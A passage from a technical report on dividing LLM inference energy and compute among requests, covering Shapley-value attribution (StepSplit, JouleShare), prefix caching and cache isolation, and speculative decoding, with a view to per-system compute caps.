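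The drawback is that each non-empty group of requests needs its own run on the chips. N requests form 2^N − 1 such groups, so 8 requests need 255 runs and 32 need about 4.3 billion. The runs also measure batches that never occurred. In the JouleShare tests, removing some requests from a batch often changed the length of the remaining answers, typically by a few dozen tokens. StepSplit avoids these length changes by holding every answer to the length it had in the real run.

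### How StepSplit computes the Shapley value from one run

StepSplit replaces the 2^N − 1 runs with a formula for the energy of a step. Luo and colleagues served batches of 1 to 256 identical-length requests and metered the chips. For Qwen2.5-7B with 512-token prompts, one decode step took 2.66 J with a single request and 9.15 J with 256. The points in between lie close to a straight line, so a step costs about 2.6 J whatever it contains, plus about 0.025 J for each request in it. The fixed part grows with the size of the model, at roughly 0.2 J per gigabyte of weights on an H100 from 7 to 72 billion parameters, which is what one would expect if it mostly pays for reading the weights. This gives a simple law:

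energy of a step = a + the own energies of the requests in it

Here a is the part of a step's energy that the requests share. The energy a request adds to a step depends only on its own tokens. For a prompt, this energy has a term proportional to the prompt's length and an attention term that grows with the square of that length. For an output token, it has a constant term and a term that grows with the context, because the chip reads a longer KV cache.

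Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) independently found a related pattern with different software. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* models a batch's energy as a fixed amount, mostly prefill, plus a constant amount for each output step. On an H200 chip, they ran a batch of 16 requests with 4,000-token prompts through a 1-billion-parameter model. When they lengthened the answers from 10 to 512 tokens, the energy per output token fell from 7.46 J to 0.72 J, while the batch's total rose from 1,190 J to 5,930 J. They warn that the pattern is only approximate for very long outputs, where each step uses more energy as the KV cache grows. StepSplit's context term covers that case.

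With this law, the Shapley value follows in a few lines. By its fourth property, one can divide each part of the energy separately and add up the results. A request's own energy is the same in every order, so the request pays all of it. In a step that m requests share, whichever of them joins first adds a and the others add nothing. Each of the m comes first in an equal fraction of the orders, so each pays a/m on average. The total is:

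φᵢ = (own energy of request i) + (the sum of a/m over every step it takes part in)

Economists have known this result since the 1970s, when they used it to divide the cost of an airport runway among planes that need different lengths. StepSplit adds evidence that the energy of a batch follows the same pattern as the runway's cost.

In the earlier batching example, request A (1,000-token prompt) took part in steps 1 to 500, B (6,000 tokens) in steps 1 to 101, and C (200 tokens) in steps 2 to 301. The next table gives the number of steps each request adds for each order of joining.

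| Order of joining | Steps A adds | Steps B adds | Steps C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 399 | 101 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 199 | 101 | 200 |
| C, A, B | 200 | 0 | 300 |
| C, B, A | 199 | 1 | 300 |
| **Average** | **332.8** | **33.8** | **133.3** |

The shortcut gives the same answer. A's share is half of step 1, a third of steps 2 to 101, half of steps 102 to 301 and all of the last 199, for a total of 332.8 steps.

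To convert steps to energy, suppose the batch ran on Qwen2.5-7B. Round figures that fit Luo and colleagues' measurements are 2.7 J for the shared part of each step, 0.02 J for each prompt token and 0.025 J for each output token. The batch then uses about 1,517 J. The Shapley shares are 931 J for A, 214 J for B and 372 J for C. The other rules divide the batch's energy quite differently.

| Rule | A | B | C |
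|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (weights only) | 19% | 75% | 6% |
| Tokens, each output token counted five times | 30% | 56% | 15% |
| Energy when run alone | 53% | 15% | 32% |
| Chip time, split equally within each step | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| Shapley value | 61% | 14% | 24% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

B accounts for three quarters of the arithmetic but only a seventh of the energy, because prefill completes its operations in two steps. A accounts for a fifth of the arithmetic but keeps the chip running for 500 steps, and it is the only request running in the last 199.

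The example also shows a problem with Aguirre's call for marginal energy. Taken literally, a request's marginal energy is the energy the company would have saved by not serving it. Without B, the batch would still have needed 500 steps, so B's marginal energy is only the 123 J of its own work. C's is 12 J and A's is 570 J. These add up to 704 J, which leaves more than half of the batch's energy unassigned. A reporting standard would have to specify whether "marginal" means this or an average such as the Shapley value.

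### How far the simple rules miss

The gap can be just as large in a real batch. Luo and colleagues took eight requests with the lengths of real conversations on Microsoft's Azure cloud and measured the energy used by each of the 255 possible groups of them. One request had a 4,157-token prompt and a 124-token answer. Its share of the batch's energy was 356.3 J, or 27%, under the token rule, but its Shapley share was 126.8 J, or 10%. The request accounted for about 39% of the tokens the model processed, and so roughly 39% of the operations.

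Under the formula, the request's Shapley share is low because it took part in 124 of the batch's 413 steps and always shared them with at least four others. Its parts add up to the shared energy of about 19 full steps, or 52 J. The remaining 75 J is its own energy, nearly all of it for the prompt.

Researchers summarize such gaps as an L1 error, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two divisions, as a fraction of the total. It is 0 if the divisions are identical and 2 if no request receives energy under both. In the three-request example, the token rule's L1 error against the Shapley value is 0.83. Each misassigned joule counts twice, once for the request that should have received it and once for the request that did, so the rule assigns about 42% of the energy to the wrong request.

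For JouleShare, Luo and colleagues ran every possible group of requests within batches of eight, on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and four kinds of task. They measured each group once under static batching and once under continuous batching, for a total of 40,800 runs. The token rule had an average L1 error of 0.440 under static batching and 0.458 under continuous batching. The rule based on running each request alone had lower errors of 0.163 and 0.207.

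The token rule's error depended mostly on how different the requests were. Under static batching, it was about 0.1 for ordinary chats, whose prompts had similar lengths, and above 0.9 for two of the models on a set that deliberately mixed short and long prompts. In the worst batch, the rule assigned 2,527.6 J to a request with an 8,254-token prompt, although its Shapley share was 974.6 J. JouleShare also includes a small statistical model that predicts Shapley shares from token counts. This model cut the average error to 0.116 and 0.177.

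The StepSplit tests were much larger, with 529,513 runs on seven models, three generations of Nvidia chips and up to 256 requests per batch. Under static batching, StepSplit's average L1 error was 0.004 to 0.043, compared with 0.134 to 0.613 for the token rule. Under continuous batching with 8 to 128 requests, StepSplit's error was 0.005 to 0.064 and the token rule's was 0.206 to 0.717. StepSplit's errors for individual requests were also small in the continuous batches of eight, where half of the requests were within 1.5% of their exact Shapley share. Among requests in those batches that used more than 1% of their batch's energy, 95% were within 8.9%.

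For batches of 16 or more, Luo and colleagues couldn't run every group of requests, so they sampled the orders in which requests could join and used StepSplit's own model to cancel some of the sampling noise. They show that this correction averages out to zero even if the model is wrong, so it shouldn't favor StepSplit. Much of the remaining error is about the size of the measurement noise.

The tests also compared ways of dividing only the shared part. For the step with the 7,142-token prompt, splitting shared energy by time assigns the requests the energy of 23.6 weight reads, though the chip reads the weights once. Two requests that were only decoding in that step would each be assigned nearly eight of those reads because of another request's prompt. The time split had an L1 error of 0.019 to 0.112 against exact Shapley values, compared with 0.011 to 0.027 for the split by steps.

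Some companies already charge customers for energy. Neuralwatt, a commercial AI service, bills each request by its share of the tokens across all requests running at the time. When Luo and colleagues applied this rule to their batches of eight, its error was 0.199 to 0.363, compared with about 0.01 for StepSplit.

### Continuous batching and several machines

Continuous batching complicates the formula because removing one request can change which steps the others share. A long prompt delays the batch while new requests queue. Once it finishes, many requests decode together and take fewer steps than they would have taken alone. A provider that applies a/m to the steps in its log misses this effect, so it charges long prompts too much and long answers too little. On the Azure conversations, the resulting error grew from 0.014 for 16 requests to 0.179 for 128.

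StepSplit corrects for it by simulating the scheduler on an ordinary processor with some requests left out, to find the steps that would have happened without them. This works because the scheduler makes the same choices whenever it has the same arrival times and lengths. Luo and colleagues estimate how long each simulated step would take and average the correction over sampled orders in which requests could join. The correction takes minutes of computing and no additional runs on AI chips, and it reduced the error on the Azure conversations to between 0.008 and 0.038.

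Large services also have to decide which machine handles each request. In another test, two groups of four H100s each ran Qwen2.5-72B, and a router sent every new request to the less busy group. For 41% to 50% of request pairs, leaving some requests out changed whether the two requests ran on the same group. When StepSplit simulated both the schedulers and the router, its error was 0.020 to 0.064, against measurement noise of 0.019 to 0.054. When it simulated the schedulers but kept every request on its original group, the error rose to between 0.070 and 0.178. A provider that wants Shapley shares would therefore need to simulate its own routing rules accurately, which would be harder if the router made random choices.

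These results come from fairly small systems. The largest model tested, Qwen2.5-72B, has 72 billion parameters, and JouleShare's tests went up to only 14 billion. The StepSplit tests also ran with prefix caching off, except for one set of experiments on shared prompts. By comparison, the rack in Epoch AI's calculation runs a trillion-parameter model for hundreds of requests at once. Requests will still share the work of reading weights at that scale, but it's unclear whether so few coefficients describe a system in which much of the work is moving data between chips.

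How much the choice of rule matters depends on the workload. On Qwen2.5-7B, the shared part made up between 11% and 90% of a batch's energy. In batches of eight, it was 83% and 89% for two sets of conversations but only 18% for a set of coding requests, whose long prompts and short answers meant that most of the energy could be attributed to individual requests.

### Splitting the weight reads in mixture-of-experts models

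Mixture-of-experts models break the assumption that every step has the same shared cost, because a step reads only the experts that its tokens use. When Luo and colleagues increased the number of requests per step from one to eight, the shared energy rose from 2.5 J to 5.9 J for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 1.3 J to 2.4 J for gpt-oss-20b, but by only 4% for the dense Qwen2.5-7B.

StepSplit handles this by accounting for each expert separately. All the requests in a step split the energy of reading the weights outside the experts, but only the requests that use an expert split the energy of reading it. If two requests use an expert, each is assigned half of that energy, and if only one does, it is assigned all of it.

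This can reverse the pattern of the dense model. In the earlier example of a layer with 256 experts, 8 per token, a prompt of several thousand tokens uses nearly all the experts in one step, while a decoding request uses only 8. If a few decoding requests share the step, the long prompt is assigned most of the expert reads. In a dense model, it would be assigned the same share as every other request.

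In 12 tests with 16 to 64 requests, splitting by expert gave errors of 0.007 to 0.036, compared with 0.011 to 0.065 for splitting each step equally. The comparison isolates the effect of the split because the researchers used the actual steps each group of requests took and fitted the energy law to the same runs. The method needs a log of the router's choices and assumes that each request uses the same experts whatever else is in the batch.

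### When a request's share depends on strangers

Luo and colleagues tested how a request's share depends on the rest of its batch. They drew 256 requests from the Azure conversations, served the first 32 as one batch, and then served the same 32 in larger batches. In the batch of 256, the Shapley shares of those 32 requests fell to between 0.29 and 0.86 of their original values. Shares fell most for requests with long answers, because most of their energy is shared. In batches from the same data, the average request's shared energy fell from 70.6 J in batches of 16 to 5.4 J in batches of 256, while its own energy stayed between 17 and 21 J.

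This dependence is reasonable for billing or carbon accounting, because a full batch uses less energy per request and shares that add up to the meter reading have to reflect that. The token rule has the same dependence in a cruder form, since it lowered the charge for each of the 32 requests to 43% of its original value.

A Shapley share of energy is unsuitable for a per-system cap, though. The same agent doing the same work could be under the cap at noon, when hundreds of unrelated requests share its steps, and over it at 3 a.m., when few do. The company couldn't know the agent's figure until the batch had run. It could also lower the figure by sending more unrelated traffic to the same chips, without making the agent any less capable. The operation count has none of these problems, because the 32 requests need the same arithmetic in either batch unless the engine has to repeat work.

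A regulator that still wanted an energy figure could assume a batch size set in advance, such as 100. It would then assign each request its own energy plus a/100 for every step, however many requests actually took part. Each figure would depend only on the request, the model and the hardware, but the figures would no longer add up to the energy the company used. In the three-request example, A's figure would be 46 J instead of 931 J.

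## Shared prefixes and cached computation

A request needs the same amount of arithmetic whatever else is in its batch, but it needs less if an earlier request has already processed part of its text. This happens constantly with agents. Claude Code, a coding agent, makes a new request each time the user sends a message, and Anthropic says that without caching, the server would have to reprocess the full history on every turn.

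### How a server reuses earlier work

The keys and values for a token depend only on that token and the tokens before it. If two requests start with the same text, called a shared prefix, their KV caches are identical up to the first difference. With prefix caching, the server keeps the cache after the first request ends, loads it for the second and processes only the new tokens. To find a match, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the prompt up to a given point. A new timestamp at the top of each prompt changes every later hash and prevents any reuse.

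Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to the model with 100 billion active parameters, and every call opens with the same 100,000 tokens of code. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, processing the code once takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP. Recomputing it at each call would take 2 × 10^18 FLOP, 100 times as much as processing it once and reusing the KV cache.

These figures count only operations that use the weights. Conventional attention adds about 76% to each pass over the code, which leaves the ratio at 100. But even with the cache, each new token must attend to the stored text, which takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per new token, more than the operations that use the weights. If every call adds 500 new tokens, the 100 calls perform about 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP on new tokens, compared with 3.5 × 10^16 for processing the code once.

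A server often computes the same prefix more than once. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a cache entry becomes available only when the first response starts, so if ten agents send the same document at the same moment, the server may process it separately for each one. According to DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, if two requests contain the same document but different questions, the second gets no benefit, because the server stored the first request only as a whole. The server then detects the overlap and stores the document separately, so a third request can reuse it.

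Cache reuse also depends on routing. OpenAI keeps cached prefixes on individual machines, and a request that lands on another machine can't use them. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect across more than 121 million calls in four Microsoft 365 products. In Deep Research, an agent that searches company documents, 80% of all context tokens came from a cache. Average reuse was 89% when consecutive calls to a model went to the same deployment (one particular instance of the service) and 29% when the second call went to a different deployment in the same region.

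### Where caches live and who may share them

Providers differ widely in how long they keep a prefix but agree more on who may reuse it. The table draws on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It also includes DeepSeek's promise, made when it announced its cache, that no user can see another's entries (DeepSeek, 2024).

| Provider | Where the cache sits | How long it lasts | Who can share it |
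|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Memory only | At least 5 minutes, or 1 hour at a higher price | One organization, or one workspace on some platforms |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.6 and later) | Individual machines, possibly in their local storage | At least 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price | One organization |
| Google Cloud (automatic caching) | Memory, then durable storage for some models | Up to 24 hours | One project |
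| Microsoft Azure | Memory, or local storage if the customer extends the lifetime | Usually 5 to 10 minutes without use, or up to 24 hours | One subscription |
| DeepSeek | Disk | A few hours to a few days after use stops | One user |

Cache isolation between accounts used to be weaker. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of about 5,000 tokens, a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers timed how long the first token of the second response took. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for random prompts. Faster responses to the matching prompts meant that the second account was using the first one's cache.

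An audit by Gu and colleagues found caching at 8 of the 17 providers it tested, and at 7 of them unrelated accounts shared a cache. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into numbers for search. Its chat model shared caches only within an organization. Shared caches are a privacy problem because an attacker can guess other people's prompts and see which guesses get fast responses. After the researchers reported the findings to the providers, at least five changed their systems or documentation.

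Isolation also makes attribution simpler. Anthropic doesn't share cached computation between companies, even if their instructions are word-for-word identical, so the server computes the instructions separately for each. The compute for a shared prefix therefore has to be divided mainly among the users and agents of one customer, though a customer that runs a popular chatbot may have millions of users.

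### Why the bill is a poor guide

Providers charge a reduced price to read cached tokens, and some charge extra to write them. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write a prefix to the five-minute cache and twice the normal price for the one-hour cache. Reading the prefix costs a tenth of the normal price on most models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges 1.25 or 2.5 times the normal price for writes, depending on the lifetime, and a tenth or a twentieth for reads. Google discounts cached tokens by 90%.

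On Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 per million input tokens, the 100 calls over 100,000 tokens of code would cost $40 without caching. With the five-minute cache they cost $2.48, made up of $0.50 for the write and $1.98 for the 99 reads. Caching cuts the bill for the code 16-fold and the operations needed to process it 100-fold. On Claude Fable 5.2, the bill falls 27-fold for the same reduction in operations.

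Billed token counts are more useful than prices because providers list cached and uncached tokens separately, but the counts don't always match what the chips did. OpenAI uses the minimum lifetime to determine which tokens qualify for the lower price, and it doesn't guarantee that the server reuses the stored keys and values. A customer who extends a prefix's minimum lifetime from 30 minutes to 12 hours pays for a new write even if the prefix is still in the cache. A provider that wants to count operations should therefore record how many tokens the engine loaded from the cache and how many it computed.

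Anthropic and OpenAI both limit how many tokens a customer may use per minute. Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from cache toward the limit, while OpenAI counts them in full. The code in the example would count as 10 million tokens at OpenAI and 100,000 at Anthropic.

### Four ways to charge for a shared prefix

One rule is to attribute computation to the request that first triggered it, and none of it to later requests that reuse the result. The attributed amounts add up to the work done because one request triggers each computation. *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) describes a working version called PrefixShield. It counts each new block of KV cache once, against the customer group whose request created it, and doesn't count reuse. When memory runs short, it first removes blocks from groups that have created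 more than their allowance. In one test, one group kept reusing the same prefix while another flooded the cache. The first group's hit rate was 85%, compared with 5% under the usual policy of removing the least recently used blocks.

PrefixShield discourages flooding, but the same rule would be easy to exploit under a cap. A company could have a throwaway session process a long document, then let the agent it cares about read the result without the processing counting toward that agent's cap. Wang and Buyya also avoid the hardest case by having groups compete for memory without reusing each other's text. They note that such reuse would need rules for several owners.

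An equal split divides the compute used to process the text among all the requests that used it, and these shares also add up to the total. Each share shrinks as more requests use the prefix, even if those requests are pointless. If a company sent 9,900 trivial requests over the same code, its agent's share would fall from 2 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP. The provider also can't calculate the final share until the cache entry expires, because another request might still use it.

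Attributing the full compute for a shared prefix to every request that uses it treats each request as though it had processed the prefix itself. The attributed amounts then add up to far more compute than was used. But the figure for a request depends only on its own length and the model, so a company can't lower it by rearranging traffic or caching, only by giving the agent less to read. A milder version counts each distinct prefix once per agent, however many calls use it. This is closer to Aguirre's compute causal graph, which is a set of computations, so the processing of a shared prefix appears in an agent's graph once.

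The last option is to charge nothing for reuse. This is the same as charging the first user, except when no user's request computed the text. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both let customers "pre-warm" a cache with a request that processes a prompt and generates no output. If the meter covers only requests that produce answers, this work is charged to no one, and the charges add up to less than the total compute used. Companies would then have a reason to move as much work as possible into pre-warming.

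Suppose ten agents use the same code, each makes 100 calls, and the server processes the code once, either for the first agent or in a pre-warming request. The table gives the FLOP each rule assigns for the code.

| Rule | First agent | Each other agent | Sum, relative to the work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user pays | 2 × 10^16 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal split | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 | 1 |
| Full charge at every call | 2 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^18 | 1,000 |
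| Full charge once per agent | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 | 10 |
| Free reuse after pre-warming | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Charges in a bill or an energy report must add up to the total compute used, but charges under a per-system cap need not, because a regulator would compare each system with the limit separately. Under a cap, a company must not be able to reduce a system's figure by choosing which session goes first or by adding traffic. Charging each agent once for the full computation of a shared prefix meets that requirement better than the other rules, although it counts some work several times.

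Real services reuse less computation than the example does. In the Microsoft data, Deep Research would have had about five times as many prompt tokens if every call's prompt were counted in full as the servers computed. The ratio was two for an office assistant and 1.4 for ordinary company chat. The choice of attribution rule matters most for agents, the systems a cap would target.

### A test of the equal split

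Luo and colleagues tested some of these rules on energy in an extension of StepSplit, their method for calculating Shapley shares from a single run. The Shapley value divides the energy used to process a shared prefix once equally among the requests that use it, as it does the energy used to read the weights. The researchers ran four groups of eight requests on Qwen2.5-7B, using an H100 with prefix caching on. Two groups came from a record of real agent traffic. In the third, eight conversations opened with the same 1,024-token system prompt, and in the fourth, each prompt was the beginning of the next, as in a long conversation. They measured the energy of all 255 non-empty subsets of each group and emptied the cache before every run.

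The cache saved 5% to 25% of each group's energy. The equal split had an L1 error of 0.002 to 0.011 against the exact Shapley values, about the same as the difference between two measurements of those values. Assigning the shared prefix's energy to its first user gave an error of 0.020 to 0.132, lowest on the shared system prompt and highest, at 0.090 or more, on the agent traffic. Token counts that left out caching had an error of 0.538 to 1.417. An error of 1.417 means that 71% of the energy was assigned to the wrong requests.

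The test shows that measured energy follows the pattern the formula assumes. Luo and colleagues had fitted the formula's coefficients on runs without cached prefixes, and it still predicted the results. The low error of the equal split doesn't prove that it is the fairest rule, because the Shapley value requires an equal split by definition.

All eight requests in a group arrived together or half a second apart, so the test didn't cover text that a server had cached hours before. For a service that runs continuously, Luo and colleagues divide time into windows and treat the cache's contents at the start of each window as given. They split the compute for a prefix equally among the requests that use it in the window when the server computes it, and assign none to requests that reuse it in later windows.

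### Work done before the measurement begins

The same problem arises for any FLOP/s figure, because the server may have processed the cached text before the measured interval began. Suppose a server processes the 100,000 tokens of code at 9:00, and the agent makes its 100 calls over 1,000 seconds starting at 9:10, each adding 500 new tokens. Counting only operations that use the weights, the chips perform 10^16 FLOP during those 1,000 seconds, or 10^13 FLOP/s. If we also count the code in full for each call, the agent's rate is 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 200 times higher.

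The two versions of Aguirre's rate lead to different results. If the rate is the change in Output Compute, the lower rate is correct, because the processing of the code stops counting after the first answer, just as training does. If it is the compute used to produce the next output, one could argue that each answer "used" the code's processing, which would support the higher rate.

The lower rate seems the better interpretation because it describes what the chips did during the interval. But it leaves a loophole, since an agent could read and reason at high speed for hours, store the results in a 12-hour cache, and then answer at a low measured rate. A meter would detect the fast phase only if it attributed that phase to the same agent.

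Counting only fresh operations also makes the rate uneven. If the first call takes 10 seconds, processing the code alone requires 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and later calls run far below that rate. If the agent then pauses until the cache entry expires, its next call must process all of the code again. A regulator could smooth these spikes by averaging over an hour or by spreading the first computation over the life of the cache entry, but a longer average would also hide real bursts of activity.

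### Sessions that wait

An agent spends much of its time waiting for a test to finish, a search to return or a person to reply. The chips perform no operations for it during these gaps, but its KV cache may still occupy memory that other requests could use. Arya and colleagues found that if servers kept the caches of Deep Research sessions throughout, model inference would take up only 5.6% of the time the caches were held.

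Cached context can take up a lot of memory. Microsoft's models are confidential, so the researchers converted tokens to bytes using the layout of Llama 2 70B, an older open model. On that layout, the 100,000 tokens of code would fill 33 gigabytes, about two fifths of the memory on an H100, and a Deep Research session at the 99th percentile would not fit on one chip. A model with a compressed cache needs much less, around 3.5 gigabytes for the same code with Kimi K2.6. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) reports 3 to 134 gigabytes of reusable context on the model GLM-4.7 for two commercial coding agents and a test agent.

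A waiting session uses zero FLOP/s, but that figure omits the storage its cached prefix occupies, which providers already price. Google charges for storage by the hour when a customer creates a cache explicitly. A developer's forum post, *Gemini explicit context cache creation billing*, quotes $4.50 per million tokens per hour for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with $1.25 to process a million tokens of input. Storing a prefix for an hour costs as much as processing it 3.6 times.

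Memory use would be a poor substitute for counting operations, though. In *Who Pays for the KV Cache?*, Urista (2026) simulated a server with four customers and divided its cost among requests according to how much KV memory each held and for how long. This left 83% of the cost unassigned, because providers size the memory for peak demand and most of it was empty. On a real H100, the KV cache was between 0.7% and 8.1% full while the chip's reported utilization was 97% to 99%.

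Providers can free memory by deleting the caches of waiting sessions, but then they have to recompute them later. *ThunderAgent* (2026) describes a scheduler that lowers the priority of an agent's cache the longer its tools take, so an agent with slow tools is more likely to need recomputation. How often this happens depends on how much memory the provider has. When Arya and colleagues replayed the Deep Research traffic and deleted caches after an idle hour, the memory needed at the peak fell from 502 to 141 terabytes, while the share of calls that had to recompute their context rose only from 4.1% to 4.5%. With a tenth of the memory that the busiest hour required, deleting the least recently used caches forced 63% of calls to recompute. Keeping a 4-bit copy of each cache instead of deleting it reduced that to 13.6%. The same agent doing the same task could therefore use several times as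 many operations at a provider that is short of memory.

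## Speculative decoding and other discarded work

Servers do some work that never appears in any answer, such as recomputing deleted caches. Many also use speculative decoding, guessing several tokens ahead, checking the guesses with the full model and throwing away the wrong ones.

### One round, step by step

An ordinary decode step spends most of its time reading the weights from memory, so processing five tokens for a user takes little longer than processing one. The server knows only the first of those five tokens, so it guesses the other four using a method that needs much less compute. *Speculative Decoding* (2022) applied this idea to models that turn one text into another. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gave the version that later systems build on, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues published an equivalent method in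 2023.

With a draft length of four, a small draft model proposes four tokens, one after another. The full model then processes five tokens in a single step, starting with the last token of the answer so far, which it hasn't processed yet, followed by the four proposed tokens. The step produces five probability distributions, one for the token that should follow each of the five.

The server checks the guesses in order. It keeps a guess if the full model assigns it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. Otherwise, it keeps the guess with a probability equal to the full model's probability divided by the draft model's, so a token with a draft probability of 40% and a full-model probability of 30% is kept three times in four. At the first rejection, the server drops that guess and all later ones, because they were predicted from text that included it. It then samples a replacement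 from the full model's probabilities minus the draft model's, with negative values set to zero and the rest rescaled to sum to one. If the server keeps all four guesses, it samples an extra token from the fifth set of probabilities.

Each round therefore delivers between one and five tokens. Leviathan and colleagues prove that speculative decoding produces any given text with exactly the same probability as the full model alone. In one of their examples, the full model needed nine passes to produce a 38-token sentence.

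### Operations per delivered token

If every guess has the same probability p of surviving and the draft length is g, then:

expected tokens per round = 1 + p + p² + … + p^g = (1 − p^(g+1)) / (1 − p)

The 1 is the token that the full model always supplies, p is the chance that the first guess survives, p² the chance that the first two do, and so on. The full model processes g + 1 positions however many guesses survive. If the draft model uses a fraction c of the full model's operations per token, the operations per delivered token, relative to ordinary decoding, are:

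(g + 1 + g × c) × (1 − p) / (1 − p^(g+1))

The table uses g = 4. Its last column sets c at 7.5%, which is roughly right when a model with 0.6 billion parameters drafts for one with 8 billion. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested such a pair in *Speculative Decoding: Performance or Illusion?* (2026).

| Chance that a guess survives | Tokens delivered per round | Relative operations per token, full model only | Relative operations per token, with draft model |
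|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

In the earlier batching example, request A had a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer and used about 300 trillion FLOP, a third of them in decode. With p at 0.7, decode would take about 180 trillion FLOP instead of 100 trillion, which would raise A's total by 27%. Request B, with its 6,000-token prompt and 100-token answer, would use 1.3% more. A separate draft model also has to process the prompt, and the formula leaves out that compute.

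The formula also assumes that every guess is equally likely to be accepted, independently of the others. For GLM-4.5-Air, one of the models Liu and colleagues tested, the acceptance rate fell from 0.92 for the first guess to 0.68 for the second and 0.38 for the third. Variation between rounds also causes errors. If p is 0.5 in half of the rounds and 0.9 in the other half, a round delivers 3.0 tokens on average, but the formula gives 2.8 for the average p of 0.7. The formula is good for estimates, but a provider that wants an exact count has to log what the engine did.

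### Acceptance rates in current systems

Servers no longer need a separate draft model. Some models have extra output layers that predict further tokens. Block drafters are small networks that propose a whole run of tokens in one pass. N-gram lookup, which takes the least compute, drafts without a network by copying text that followed the same words earlier. *Beneath the Tokens* (Sah, 2026) describes a small test of a drafter that Google supplies for one of its Gemma models, guessing two tokens at a time. Typical rounds delivered 2.4 to 2.6 of a possible three tokens, so the full model processed about 1.2 positions per delivered token.

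Longer drafts waste more compute. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the block drafter that DeepSeek uses in its own service. In offline tests on a small model with fixed-length drafts, the full model kept 76.9% of tokens on math, 67.6% on code and 45.7% on chat. These rates include the token that the full model adds itself, so they imply that it processed about 1.3, 1.5 and 2.2 positions per delivered token. A meter that assigns a fixed amount of compute to each output token would give the same figure for a math answer and a chat answer of equal length, although the chat answer took about 70% more decode operations.

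The gap can be much larger. In *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured a drafter that has the full model check 16 tokens per step. One coding model kept 5.9 of them on code and 2.0 to 3.0 on conversation, so it processed roughly 2.5 positions per delivered token on code and four to eight on conversation. When Ma and colleagues served news articles in Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, three models kept only 66% to 84% as many tokens per step as in English. With a fixed draft length, a Romansh answer would take about 20% to 50% more decode operations per token than an English one.

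*Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports acceptance rates near 0.5 in every domain when a 1-billion-parameter model drafted for a 7-billion-parameter one. Chat had the highest rate at 0.565 and math the lowest at 0.518, so chat is not always the hardest text to predict. Because the order can change with the drafter, a regulator couldn't publish one correction factor for chat and another for math.

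Some servers check a tree of alternatives instead of a single chain of guesses. In Liu and colleagues' tests, widening the draft from 3 tokens to 21 raised the tokens delivered per step from 2.25 to 2.92. But the full model processed 22 positions per step instead of 4, so the positions per delivered token rose from 1.8 to 7.5. At a batch size of 64, the wide tree was slower than no speculation. It helped only when the server ran one request at a time, which is how a company would run its server if it wanted a single agent to be as fast as possible.

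### Tracing discarded guesses to a request

An inference engine tracks which request each guessed token belongs to, so it can attribute rejected tokens exactly. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) used vLLM's logs to measure rejection rates for individual requests while a coding agent ran. On average, the full model rejected 53.3% of the guesses from one drafter with extra output layers and 88.7% of those from n-gram lookup. The per-step log described earlier already captures this work if it records the positions the model processed for each request instead of the tokens it returned. The provider then only has to add the draft model's tokens.

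OpenAI already gives customers such figures for one feature, *Predicted Outputs*. A customer who expects most of an answer to match existing text, such as a file with a few edits, can supply that text as the guess. The usage record lists accepted and rejected prediction tokens (18 and 10 in one example), and the customer pays for both. OpenAI limits the feature to its older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

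However, the number of guesses checked for a request can depend on other people's traffic. DeepSeek's scheduler estimates the chance that each guess will survive, ranks the guesses of all running requests together, and selects from the top of the list as long as the extra tokens should raise the server's total output. Under moderate traffic, it checks four to six tokens per request in each step, and fewer as traffic grows, while the earlier system always checked two. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the same method in a newer model, and *AdaSpark* (2026) presents a scheduler that learns while it runs how many guesses are worth checking.

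This makes a request's operation count depend on who else is in the batch, which it otherwise doesn't. The effect can be large. When Cheng and colleagues checked only the guesses most likely to be accepted, acceptance on chat rose from 45.7% to 95.7%, so the positions per delivered token fell from about 2.2 to 1.05. The provider can still log the exact count, but the same request would have a different count an hour later. DeepSeek's drafter generates its full block before the scheduler trims it, so trimming saves none of the drafting work.

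Speculative decoding can reduce energy use even when it increases the operation count. When Ma and colleagues served requests one at a time, the best drafter for each of their 11 models saved a median of 54% of decode energy, because each reading of the weights produced more tokens. The saving shrinks in larger batches, where requests already share each reading. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2025) found that four-token drafts cut energy use by up to 29% in small batches but raised it by 26% at a batch size of 128.

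### Evicted and recomputed requests

When a server evicts a request, deleting its KV cache to free memory, the cost of rebuilding the cache depends on which part of the text is missing. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving*, give a formula for recomputing b tokens that start at position s:

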